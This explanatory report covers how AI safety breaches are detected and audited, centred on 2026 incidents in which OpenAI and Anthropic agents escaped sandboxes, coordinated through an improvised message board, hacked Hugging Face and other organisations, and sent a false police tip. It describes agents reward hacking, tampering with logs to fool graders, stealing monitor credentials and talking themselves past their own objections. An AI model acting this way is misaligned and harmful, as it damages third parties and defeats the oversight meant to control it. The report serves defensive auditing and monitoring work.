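# Audits of AI systems after a safety breach: detection, investigation and remedies

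## What counts as a breach, and what does an audit examine?

A safety-protocol breach occurs when an AI system, or the people running it, violates a rule meant to keep the system safe. In one such breach, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their sandbox and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that takes actions through tools such as a command line or a browser, and a sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to keep those actions from reaching other systems.

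Much of the vocabulary for AI breaches comes from companies' decades of dealing with break-ins to ordinary computers. Dwell time is the time between the start of an intrusion and its detection. Containment means stopping an incident from spreading before anyone fully knows its cause. The owner must then decide what to do with the system. Rollback returns it to an earlier version believed to be sound. Retraining, which has no close counterpart in ordinary computing, is further or repeated training meant to remove a fault from a model's behaviour. Decommissioning takes a model out of use permanently, whether or not the owner keeps its files.

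These choices make little sense until somebody has established what went wrong. In an audit, people who did not do the work under review check a system and its records against stated claims or rules. An incident investigation examines one event to establish what happened, why, and whether it could happen again.

### Three kinds of breach

An unauthorised modification is the easiest breach to describe. It is a change to a model's weights, instructions, training data or surrounding software made without approval from anyone with the authority to give it. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering innocuous questions on the social network X with talk of "white genocide" in South Africa. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says Unauthorized Modification Made Grok Spout White Genocide* reports xAI's explanation that somebody had changed the bot's instructions at about 3:15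 a.m. on May 14. The company also said the change had bypassed its code review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

This was an unauthorised modification because it lacked approval, regardless of how bad the output was. Two months later, Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler" and xAI removed a directive from its instructions, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). If someone with authority had approved that directive, the July episode was a bad decision and falls outside the definition, although users saw similar output.

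A system can also act outside its authorised scope when nobody has altered it. In September 2026 OpenAI published six reports of misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* lists cases including models that hid mistakes from users, inserted instructions for future versions of themselves, and uploaded files to the internet to create citations.

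How a breach is defined has practical consequences. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki site. OpenAI officials knew and chose not to disclose it. The company later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It then wrote criteria for cases that fall short of a security breach, which became *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Under the definition used here, the wiki case is a breach whatever a security team would call it, because the agents' task did not include taking over a stranger's website.

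A developer can also commit a breach by failing to follow its own safety rules, even if the model does nothing wrong. Fortune's *OpenAI violated California’s AI safety law* (2026) covers one such allegation. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the safeguards its published safety framework required for a model of that risk level. OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework. In September, according to Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (2026), the group complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. Both are allegations from the same critic, but an outsider could check the second more easily because it depends on whether documents were published, not on how a policy is interpreted.

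The Hugging Face incident combined at least two of these, and possibly all three. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents created administrator accounts and installed plug-ins on Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Nobody had approved those changes, so they were unauthorised modifications, even though agents rather than people made them. The agents also went far outside their scope when they reached the public internet, ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

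Whether OpenAI broke its own rules is in dispute. On June 27, before the intrusion, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI has conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but this is an admission about judgement, not about breaking a rule. California Attorney General Rob Bonta goes further in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleging that the company failed to comply with its own internal policies. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri responded in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every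 major laboratory has identified.

### The parts that can be at fault

An AI product consists of a model and a lot of ordinary software, and the fault can be in any part of it. The examples below come from OpenAI's technical report, except the one about Grok.

| Part | What it is | Example of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model responds | Rewards in training strengthened a habit of probing the surrounding infrastructure |
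| System prompt | Standing instructions that a model receives before any user's message | Somebody changed Grok's without approval |
| Harness | The software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and limits | OpenAI ran the tests without the automatic review of risky actions that it uses in production |
| Training data | The examples and tasks from which a model learns | One task depended on online files that the agent had no means of reaching |
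| Sandbox | The isolated environment in which an agent works | The package server inside it offered a path to the internet |
| Access permissions | The credentials and rights that settle what an agent can reach | Many separate runs shared one credential for the package server |

In five of the six rows, the weakness came from OpenAI's own choice of rewards, tasks, server and shared credential, not from tampering. An auditor who looked only for unapproved changes would have missed all five.

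Auditors also need to define "model" before an audit begins, because a finding about one model may not hold for others in the same family. Developers keep checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at particular points in training. They also train derivative models from another model's weights or outputs, and these may inherit that model's faults. After the July incident, OpenAI shut down its work with the family of models responsible, by July 23 according to the company. On July 29 it shut down a further, little-used checkpoint that it had since identified.

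### Compliance audits

A compliance audit establishes whether people followed the written rules. The evidence is mostly documents, such as policies, approval records, change logs and minutes of the meetings where somebody decided to proceed, along with interviews with staff. In the Grok case, an auditor would ask for the record of who reviewed the May 14 change. The auditor reports whether the records show that people did what the rule required, but does not assess whether the rule was any good.

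Auditors can assess an organisation against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023), which is for organisations that provide or use AI-based products. It sets requirements for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving an "AI management system", meaning the organisation's arrangements for managing AI risks and opportunities. India has adopted an identical text as a national standard, *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024). Because the requirements concern how an organisation runs itself, a company could satisfy them and still own a model that breaks out of its sandbox. A clean audit against the standard is therefore evidence about management and only indirectly about any particular model.

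A developer's own safety framework deals more directly with the model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts models by how dangerous their capabilities are. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, describes its two levels for cybersecurity. "High" requires the company to tighten security, guard against misuse after release, protect against deceptive or unpredictable behaviour when its own researchers use the model heavily, and help defenders prepare. "Critical" applies to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. At that level, OpenAI has promised to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

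An auditor could check this up to a point, but the wording leaves room for dispute. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, who thinks that a plain reading puts the July models at Critical, also told Nolan that the threshold refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used against Hugging Face might not qualify. The February dispute was also about wording. OpenAI said the extra protections applied only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" the ability to work independently over long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. A compliance audit can be no more definite than the rule it applies, and when a company writes its own rules, any ambiguity in them is the company's own work.

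An auditor would have to settle which document governs before examining the records. Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as voluntary, but Fortune had reported in February that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made OpenAI's safety commitments binding. For the purposes of that law, OpenAI designates a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which overlaps with the Preparedness Framework in some areas.

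### Technical audits

A technical audit checks whether a system is what its developer claims it is and whether it behaves as claimed. Auditors examine the model files, configurations and access rights, and run their own tests. To confirm the system's identity, they usually compare it with a known-good baseline, which is a trusted earlier record or copy. To check its behaviour, they have little choice but to run the model and observe it. They can conclude that the files match the approved ones, or that the model refused a given class of request at a given rate under stated conditions, but they cannot rule out behaviour that the tests did not try to elicit.

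In practice the same people may do both jobs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as work in which outsiders, given deep access to a developer's confidential information, check whether what it says about safety and security is true and whether its systems and conduct meet the standards that apply to them. It also grades audits by how much confidence their findings deserve.

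Two of their warnings look well judged after July. First, they argued in January 2026 that auditors should examine the whole organisation, because a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to outsiders. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had no intention of releasing, and an audit confined to public products would have missed it. Second, they warned that developers keep adjusting models and the software around them, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding is valid, and the finding to lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

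### Incident investigations

An investigator starts from an event and works backwards. The main evidence is server logs, preserved copies of the affected machines, and transcripts. A transcript records the reasoning and actions of an agent during one run, along with the results returned to it. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is what a model writes before it answers or acts. It gives AI investigators a kind of evidence that investigators of ordinary software faults have never had, though it is unclear how far they can trust it. OpenAI found that the models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs to fool the automatic graders. It also found that the models were highly explicit about this in their chains of thought, and that none of the attempts it observed had changed the logs that graders and monitors see.

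An investigator can use such material to suggest a cause, usually with some uncertainty. The July evaluation consisted of 898 hacking exercises, including 198 (about 22%) that OpenAI's models had never solved. Of the exercises that agents discussed on their improvised message board, 93% came from those 198. One can reasonably infer that impossible tasks pushed agents towards forbidden methods. It is less clear how much of the effect comes from difficulty itself, because difficult tasks also produce longer runs, and OpenAI found that longer work raised the chance of an agent joining in.

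The time window an audit covers also limits its conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two independent research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of July 7 to 13. OpenAI's own chronology starts on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to the package server, and records agents reaching the internet through that server on May 26. Transcripts from one week in July can show how agents cooperated in the attack, but they are poor evidence of how that habit developed.

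### Why reading the code is not enough

AI models are harder to audit than ordinary software. In ordinary software, a programmer wrote each instruction, so a patient reviewer can in principle find the line that causes a fault. A model also runs on code, but that code mostly performs arithmetic on the weights, which are numbers set during training. The model's behaviour comes from these weights, so the code would look nearly the same for a well-behaved model and a dangerous one.

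OpenAI's investigators found a clear case of training making a model more likely to look for security flaws. During training, an agent was asked to recreate a software library without access to the original. It could only feed inputs to the hidden library and compare results. The agent found a flaw that let it write files to where the library was stored, obtained the original and copied it into its submission. The grading system gave it full credit for a correct answer. This type of training strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, so the model became a little more inclined to look for such flaws. OpenAI measured a rising rate of out-of-bounds probing over one of the training runs behind the July model. A code review would not have found an instruction to break into things, because no engineer wrote one.

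The system prompt is the only part of a model's guidance that anyone can read, but its text doesn't show how much it changes the model's behavior. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and system prompt could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold, though a small tendency remained. OpenAI had to build a new test to measure this reduction. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word, but this understates the effect of instructions.

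An auditor has to sample a model's behaviour, and the results depend on the test conditions. OpenAI's agents were more likely to join the message board and the attack when their tasks were harder and their runs longer. Some of the July runs were far longer than OpenAI's public products allow. An auditor who gave the same model easy tasks and short runs would probably have seen very little of this behaviour.

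## How have real breaches come to light?

In 2026 AI companies seldom caught a breach while it was happening. They learned of most disclosed breaches weeks or months later, by searching old records or from someone outside the company. The Hugging Face incident is the best documented of these breaches. It was unusual because OpenAI's staff saw parts of it several times before anyone connected them.

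### The Hugging Face incident, signal by signal

The agents' cooperation began with faulty tasks. According to OpenAI, a training run on May 8 gave an agent a spreadsheet exercise that required files from Google Drive, although the agent had no internet access. The agent tried to make Artifactory, the package server, fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file on the server, where agents had been able to write since at least April 20. At 17:06 UTC on May 12, another agent that was missing a protein database file reasoned that some other agent might have it and left a note on Artifactory asking for an upload.

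Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. None of this required hacking, because the shared credential for downloading packages also let agents post messages. Tools that detect break-ins therefore had nothing to find. Investigators worked out the May 12 date afterwards, and nobody had ignored a warning.

The first real warning came two weeks later, 46 days before the breach of Hugging Face. On May 26, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly using information from the message board. At about the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed instances of unauthorized internet access. OpenAI's report does not describe what the team did next.

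On the evening of June 26, agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation at the centre of the incident, gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day, OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert about a port sweep, a check of many machines on the network for services to connect to. After this alert, on-call staff advised that the run could continue.

That advice looks worse because the responders already knew that agents were using Artifactory both as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network. ExploitGym exists to make models hack things, so an alert about hacking could look like a normal part of the test, which may explain the advice. But the exercises were supposed to stay inside their sandboxes, and a sweep of the research network strongly suggested that they had not.

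The agents kept using Artifactory heavily for another week, and the server went down under the load late on July 4. Monitoring raised an alert on July 5, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC. They found an account and plug-ins that the agents had added, along with unapproved repositories. OpenAI had a rebuilt server running by early the next morning.

An outage prompted the first proper investigation of the compromise, but even then the picture was incomplete. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered that agents were communicating. Yet by then the June 27 responders had known about the board for eight days, and the team that spotted it in May had known for about 40 days. People at OpenAI had detected the problem, but the information had not reached the colleagues who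 could act on it.

Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, after OpenAI blocked the vulnerable routes through Artifactory and withdrew the shared credential from new runs. Agents were back on the internet at 00:06 UTC on July 8. By that afternoon they had a second message board, which they made by writing messages into folder names. On July 10 an agent found credentials belonging to 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

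At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, July 11, a production machine at Hugging Face returned confidential configuration data when it processed a dataset that an agent had prepared. By 16:07 an agent was running its own commands on Hugging Face's systems. The intrusion continued until July 13, and OpenAI reports no alert of its own from those three days.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise in its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. When it published this account on July 16, it knew that an autonomous agent system had attacked it, but not whose system it was or which model was behind it. It also said that it had improved its alerting so that a serious signal now reaches a responder within minutes on any day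 of the week. The intrusion ran over a weekend, which suggests that weekend cover was part of the problem, though the company does not say so.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17 as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving the access rights attached to Artifactory. Nobody linked this to Hugging Face at first, and there was little reason to, because the alert came from a new round of break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says these break-ins played no part in the Hugging Face compromise.

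The link between OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside platform. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes this exchange, drawing on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

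If the agents had stopped their activity after July 13, the July 19 alert would not have come. The server name in Hugging Face's records might still have led investigators to OpenAI, but OpenAI would have depended on Hugging Face to make that connection.

### How long did detection take?

The alert that set off OpenAI's response came 68 days after the first note on Artifactory and 8 days after the first confirmed disclosure of Hugging Face's data. Other reasonable choices of start and end points give very different delays.

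| Start | Finish | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| First note between agents, May 12 | An OpenAI team sees the message board, about May 26 | About 14 days |
| First note between agents, May 12 | Alert that set off OpenAI's response, July 19 | 68 days |
| Agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory, June 26 | Port-sweep alert, June 27 | About 1 day |
| Agents gain administrator rights on Artifactory, June 26 | OpenAI opens a security incident, July 5 | 9 days |
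| Hugging Face machine first returns confidential data, July 11 | Alert that set off OpenAI's response, July 19 | 8 days |
| Hugging Face machine first returns confidential data, July 11 | OpenAI and Hugging Face match the credentials, July 20 | 9 days |

The annual report from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, is the usual benchmark for ordinary intrusions. *M-Trends 2026* reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026). Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to a subset of intruders who stay hidden for longer, often in network-edge equipment that security tools do not cover. The median was 122 days in espionage cases and in those involving North Korean IT workers.

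OpenAI's eight days look respectable against a median of 14, and its 68 days look poor. Neither comparison is very useful, because Mandiant's figures describe victims and OpenAI owned the intruder. The proper comparison is with Hugging Face. Its technical timeline, quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* on the discussion site Tildes, has the agents inside for roughly two and a half days, far below the median. The company's reconstruction, extracted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), goes back further, to July 9, but it also covers an earlier stage in which the agents worked through other parties' systems to reach one from which they could launch the attack.

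OpenAI was a victim in one respect, since the agents took over its package server. Detection took one day if it means that somebody noticed the problem, and nine days if it means that somebody understood it. Dwell-time statistics are based on the assumption that the two happen at about the same time, which was not true here.

Mandiant's longest cases also involve people who work hard to stay hidden. OpenAI found little evidence that its agents had tried to evade human reviewers, as opposed to the automatic graders, although they encrypted many of the payloads they used in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were therefore probably easier to spot on OpenAI's own network than a professional spy would have been.

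The agents also moved fast, going from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrative access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. Two and a half days is good by the standards of ordinary incident response, but it gave the agents enough time to copy private source code. A company that only matched the industry median would respond too slowly to intruders like these.

Kutscher urges defenders to treat minor alerts as signs that a larger intrusion is coming. This advice fits the case better than his averages do. He had criminal gangs in mind, which now pass access from one group to another within seconds, but the port-sweep alert of June 27 is close to a textbook example of such a warning.

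### Would better monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which automated systems examine agents' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct. The company claims that the current version would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before July, OpenAI used this kind of monitoring mainly on its own staff's coding agents and much less on research runs.

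The claim is plausible because the models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the graders. However, OpenAI ran the test itself, after the fact, on an incident whose details it already knew. It has spent the months since July improving its ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, so one would expect its monitor to catch the July incident. Detecting a kind of breach that nobody has seen before would be a harder test.

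OpenAI's report also gives no false-alarm rate. The rate matters because the company's retrospective reviews alone covered millions of runs, and staff who are paged about hundreds of harmless runs will learn to dismiss the monitor's alerts.

Even if accurate, "more than a day" is a modest gain. An OpenAI team had seen the message board 46 days before the breach, and the port-sweep alert came 14 days before it. People received these earlier warnings and let the agents carry on, so OpenAI's new rule for responding to alerts probably matters more than the monitor. OpenAI now expects paged staff to pause an activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on June 27 would have had to stop the run, because they knew the alert was genuine.

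OpenAI reports two further checks of this kind. In preliminary experiments, the automatic review that the company had left out of the July tests would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is useful evidence, with the same caveat about hindsight. The company also says its customer-facing filters would have flagged the agents' output in ExploitGym as unsafe. This is much weaker evidence, because ExploitGym consists of hacking exercises and a filter for hacking should flag the well-behaved runs as well.

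Agents can also attack monitors. On July 19, less than three hours after the alert, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. OpenAI concluded that monitoring has to be one of several independent controls, and this episode supports that conclusion.

### What Anthropic found in its old runs

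OpenAI's public disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic to check its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review, begun on July 23, of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. By July 24 the company had found three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The earliest incident dated from April.

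The cause was more mundane than at OpenAI. Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The models therefore didn't need to break out of the environment to reach the internet. Neither company knew about the open connection until the review.

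In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was looking for a fictional company and found a real one with the same name. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. Anyone reading those transcripts at the time would have known that something had gone badly wrong.

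In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public registry for Python code. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. Nobody traced the package to an Anthropic test until the company searched its own records. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then rationalized going ahead by concluding that the internet it could see was fake.

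In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the target was real and stopped. Anthropic finds this somewhat encouraging but is cautious about drawing conclusions from three cases. The model's stopping did not help anyone detect the breach, however, and no one at Anthropic or Irregular learned why it had stopped until the July review.

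Anthropic concedes that real-time log monitoring would have helped, and that both companies could have read the transcripts more thoroughly. These cases support chain-of-thought monitoring better than OpenAI's test on its own incident does, because the evidence was in the transcripts in plain English. The Mythos 5 run is a reason for some caution, because a monitor might have accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

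Anthropic tried to notify all three affected organisations on July 27. The two it reached had not noticed the breaches.

The July search also missed a case. Anthropic says it relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, and the agents overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found these runs in August while gathering transcripts for METR's independent review of the incidents. One of them contained a fourth break-in. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system during a cybersecurity evaluation in January 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in September.

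The fourth case went unnoticed for about seven months, and an internal search missed it. It came to light because Anthropic was preparing to show its records to METR for review. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in July.

A search like this works only if the company has kept the records. Kutscher warns that the standard practice of deleting logs after 90 days leaves victims of long intrusions unable to see how the intrusions began. A 90-day limit on transcripts would have erased the January case long before August. At OpenAI, the July 19 alert came exactly 90 days after agents wrote their first file to Artifactory, so records of that first write would have just reached the limit.

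### Cases that looked like ordinary web traffic

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed another batch of incidents, some of them on the websites of federal, state and local government agencies. It had discovered them in late September, according to a White House statement quoted by Ghaffary in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. The company considers them less serious than the break-ins, with minimal real-world effects.

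Most of these breaches would have been hard for any security tool to spot. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes one model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Another took access tokens from a local government's property map and used them to query data that the public normally has to pay for. In a case closer to conventional hacking, Claude Mythos Preview used a flaw in a university's server to run commands there so that it could finish a calculation.

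On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police in the week of October 9. The department called the delay "unacceptable". Its spam filter had caught the tip, and nobody had passed it on to the department's Real-Time Crime Center, but the filter could not identify the tip as fabricated evidence from an AI company.

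Something similar happened at the State Department, where Anthropic's agents submitted 20 visa applications through a public form, according to a spokesman cited in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department did not process the applications because all of them were incomplete. To recipients, this sort of activity looks like the junk that every public website gets, so only the company running the agents is in a good position to recognise it.

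### Who noticed first?

Outsiders found some breaches. In April 2026 Anthropic said it was investigating a report that an unauthorised group had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). At the time, only selected partners were allowed to use the model. The people involved had misused the model, which had done nothing wrong itself, so searching its transcripts for misbehaviour might not have revealed the breach.

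Testers and independent researchers found other breaches. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access for its test. The Insider reports that Transluce, an outside research lab, recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumed to be OpenAI's. OpenAI had separately disclosed unexpected activity by its agents on the websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

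| Breach | Who noticed first | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents take over its package server, June 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | About 1 day to the first alert, 9 to a security incident |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July 2026 | The victim, through its own monitoring | A few days |
| Claude models break into three organisations, from April 2026 | Anthropic, in a retrospective search | Up to about 3 months |
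| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into a third party's system, January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | About 7 months |
| Claude sends a false tip to Philadelphia police, July 2026 | Anthropic, after the event | 72 days |
| Unauthorised group reaches Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | An outside source | Within the month |
| Claude Mythos 5 acts without authorisation in a UK government test | The institute running the test | Not public |
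| Agents presumed to be OpenAI's attack the Education Department's site | Transluce, an outside lab | Not public |

The developer's own live monitoring gave the first sign of a breach in only one of these eight cases, and there the staff let the run continue. Among ordinary intrusions, Kutscher reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 43% in 2024. For the victims, Anthropic's searches were outside notification, because the organisations that Anthropic reached had detected nothing and heard about the intrusion from the company whose model had carried it out.

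Anthropic appears so often in the table partly because it searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and published what it found. A company that never searched would have far fewer breaches on record. An AI expert cited in Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* suspects that leading companies have had other incidents that they either missed or did not disclose.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in the safeguards on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. The gap was still open in February, when Anthropic published its first risk report, which did not consider those platforms. The company has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It said the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

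## How would an unauthorised change to a model's files or instructions be found?

Anyone with a trustworthy record of a model's approved files can find an unauthorised change by checking the current files against that record, without running the model. Staff edit system prompts often and for good reasons, so the record of those prompts has to show who approved each version as well as what it contained.

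### Hashes, manifests and signatures

The check relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents by a fixed calculation. A common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins 185f8db3. Two different files could in theory share a SHA-256 hash, but nobody has found two that do.

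Developers of ordinary software have used hashes and signatures for decades. Models are more awkward because each consists of several files, including weights, settings and a tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model reads. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends one signature over the whole collection, since separate signatures complicate checking and let the parts drift out of step. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has published a format for this, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. It works as follows:

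1. The developer's software computes a hash of every file in the model.
2. It lists the file names and hashes in a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key made the signature and that the manifest has not changed since.
4. Before using the model, the recipient checks the signature, computes the hashes again from the files on disk and compares them with the manifest. A single mismatch means that the model fails.
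5. If the developer uses a release log, the log keeps a permanent record of the signing.

CoSAI wants developers to sign a model's files as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and its publication. It wants recipients to verify the files just before loading them into memory, because a check at download cannot detect later changes to the files on disk.

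### One altered weight

Suppose someone with access to the server changes one of a model's 30 billion weights from 0.25 to 0.5. The model's answers would probably look the same, and a test of its behaviour would be unlikely to reveal the edit. Comparing the file's hash with one recorded before the edit would reveal it at once.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash computed at loading | Match |
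|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 7c1e09… | 7c1e09… | Yes |
| Weights, part 2 | a94f52… | 03d8be… | No |
| Weights, part 3 | 51b7c0… | 51b7c0… | Yes |
| Settings | e60a3d… | e60a3d… | Yes |

If a file's hash does not match the recorded one, the loader, the program that reads the weights into memory, does not start the model. The investigator then knows which file changed, but not which weight changed or whether the change matters. Hashing large files in portions, which the OpenSSF tools allow, narrows the search. To find the weight, the investigator needs an unaltered copy to compare against.

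An intruder who alters a model file could also replace its hash in the manifest, but the signature check would then fail because the signature covers the original manifest. The intruder could produce a valid signature by signing the new manifest with a different key, so the loader also has to check who signed it. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its own models, for example, have users confirm that a particular IBM account made the signature.

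That leaves signing as the company, either with a stolen key or as an employee authorised to sign. Every check in the table would then pass.

### The release log

Sigstore, an open-source project whose tools implement the OpenSSF format, partly addresses this problem with an append-only log. Users can add entries, but nobody can alter or remove old ones unnoticed. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the log service regularly signs a summary computed from all the entries. Tampering with an old entry would change that summary.

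Sigstore also offers an alternative to long-lived signing keys, which a thief can keep using. It issues certificates that last just long enough to sign one model, and each names the responsible person or automated process. An insider with access to the signing account can still release a model in the company's name, and the log only makes the signature visible afterwards, to anyone who checks. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore goes too far in saying that monitoring these records prevents a rogue insider from doing this.

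Somebody therefore has to check the log, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) tells developers to monitor it for unexpected signings in their name.

A company would probably not want to list unreleased models in a public log. The tools also work with private logs, but the company whose insiders are under suspicion would then run the log, so an auditor would want copies of the signed summaries kept outside the company.

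### Checking the machine as well as the model

An intruder could also replace the loader with one that skips the comparison. Hardware attestation guards against this by using a security chip to report what software a machine is running. As the machine starts, each program hashes the next one before handing over control. The chip combines these hashes into a running value that software can add to but cannot reset without restarting the machine.

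An outside verifier then sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with the running value, using a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier compares the value with the one that approved software would produce. Because the number is new each time, an intruder cannot reuse a report from before the tampering.

Attestation reports a machine's state, while a related measure, verified boot, stops the machine from starting software that lacks an approved signature. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance issued by New Zealand's cybersecurity agency (NCSC-NZ) with counterparts in seven other countries, recommends verified boot for AI hardware.

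Neither measure covers the model automatically. The chip's report covers the weights only if the loader hashes them and adds the result. It is stricter to encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine with a clean report. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes a step towards this in KServe, a system for running models, which can now decrypt weights inside a shielded area of the processor. Sharif has proposed a scheme to the Internet Engineering Task Force for attesting which model a company has deployed and for signing each answer, but it is an individual's draft, not a standard.

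Attestation at start-up would have been little use on Artifactory, OpenAI's package server, because the agents apparently added their account and plug-ins while the server was running. A daily comparison of its accounts and plug-ins with an approved list would have been cruder but much more useful, because it could have exposed the changes about a week before responders found them.

### Guidance and practice

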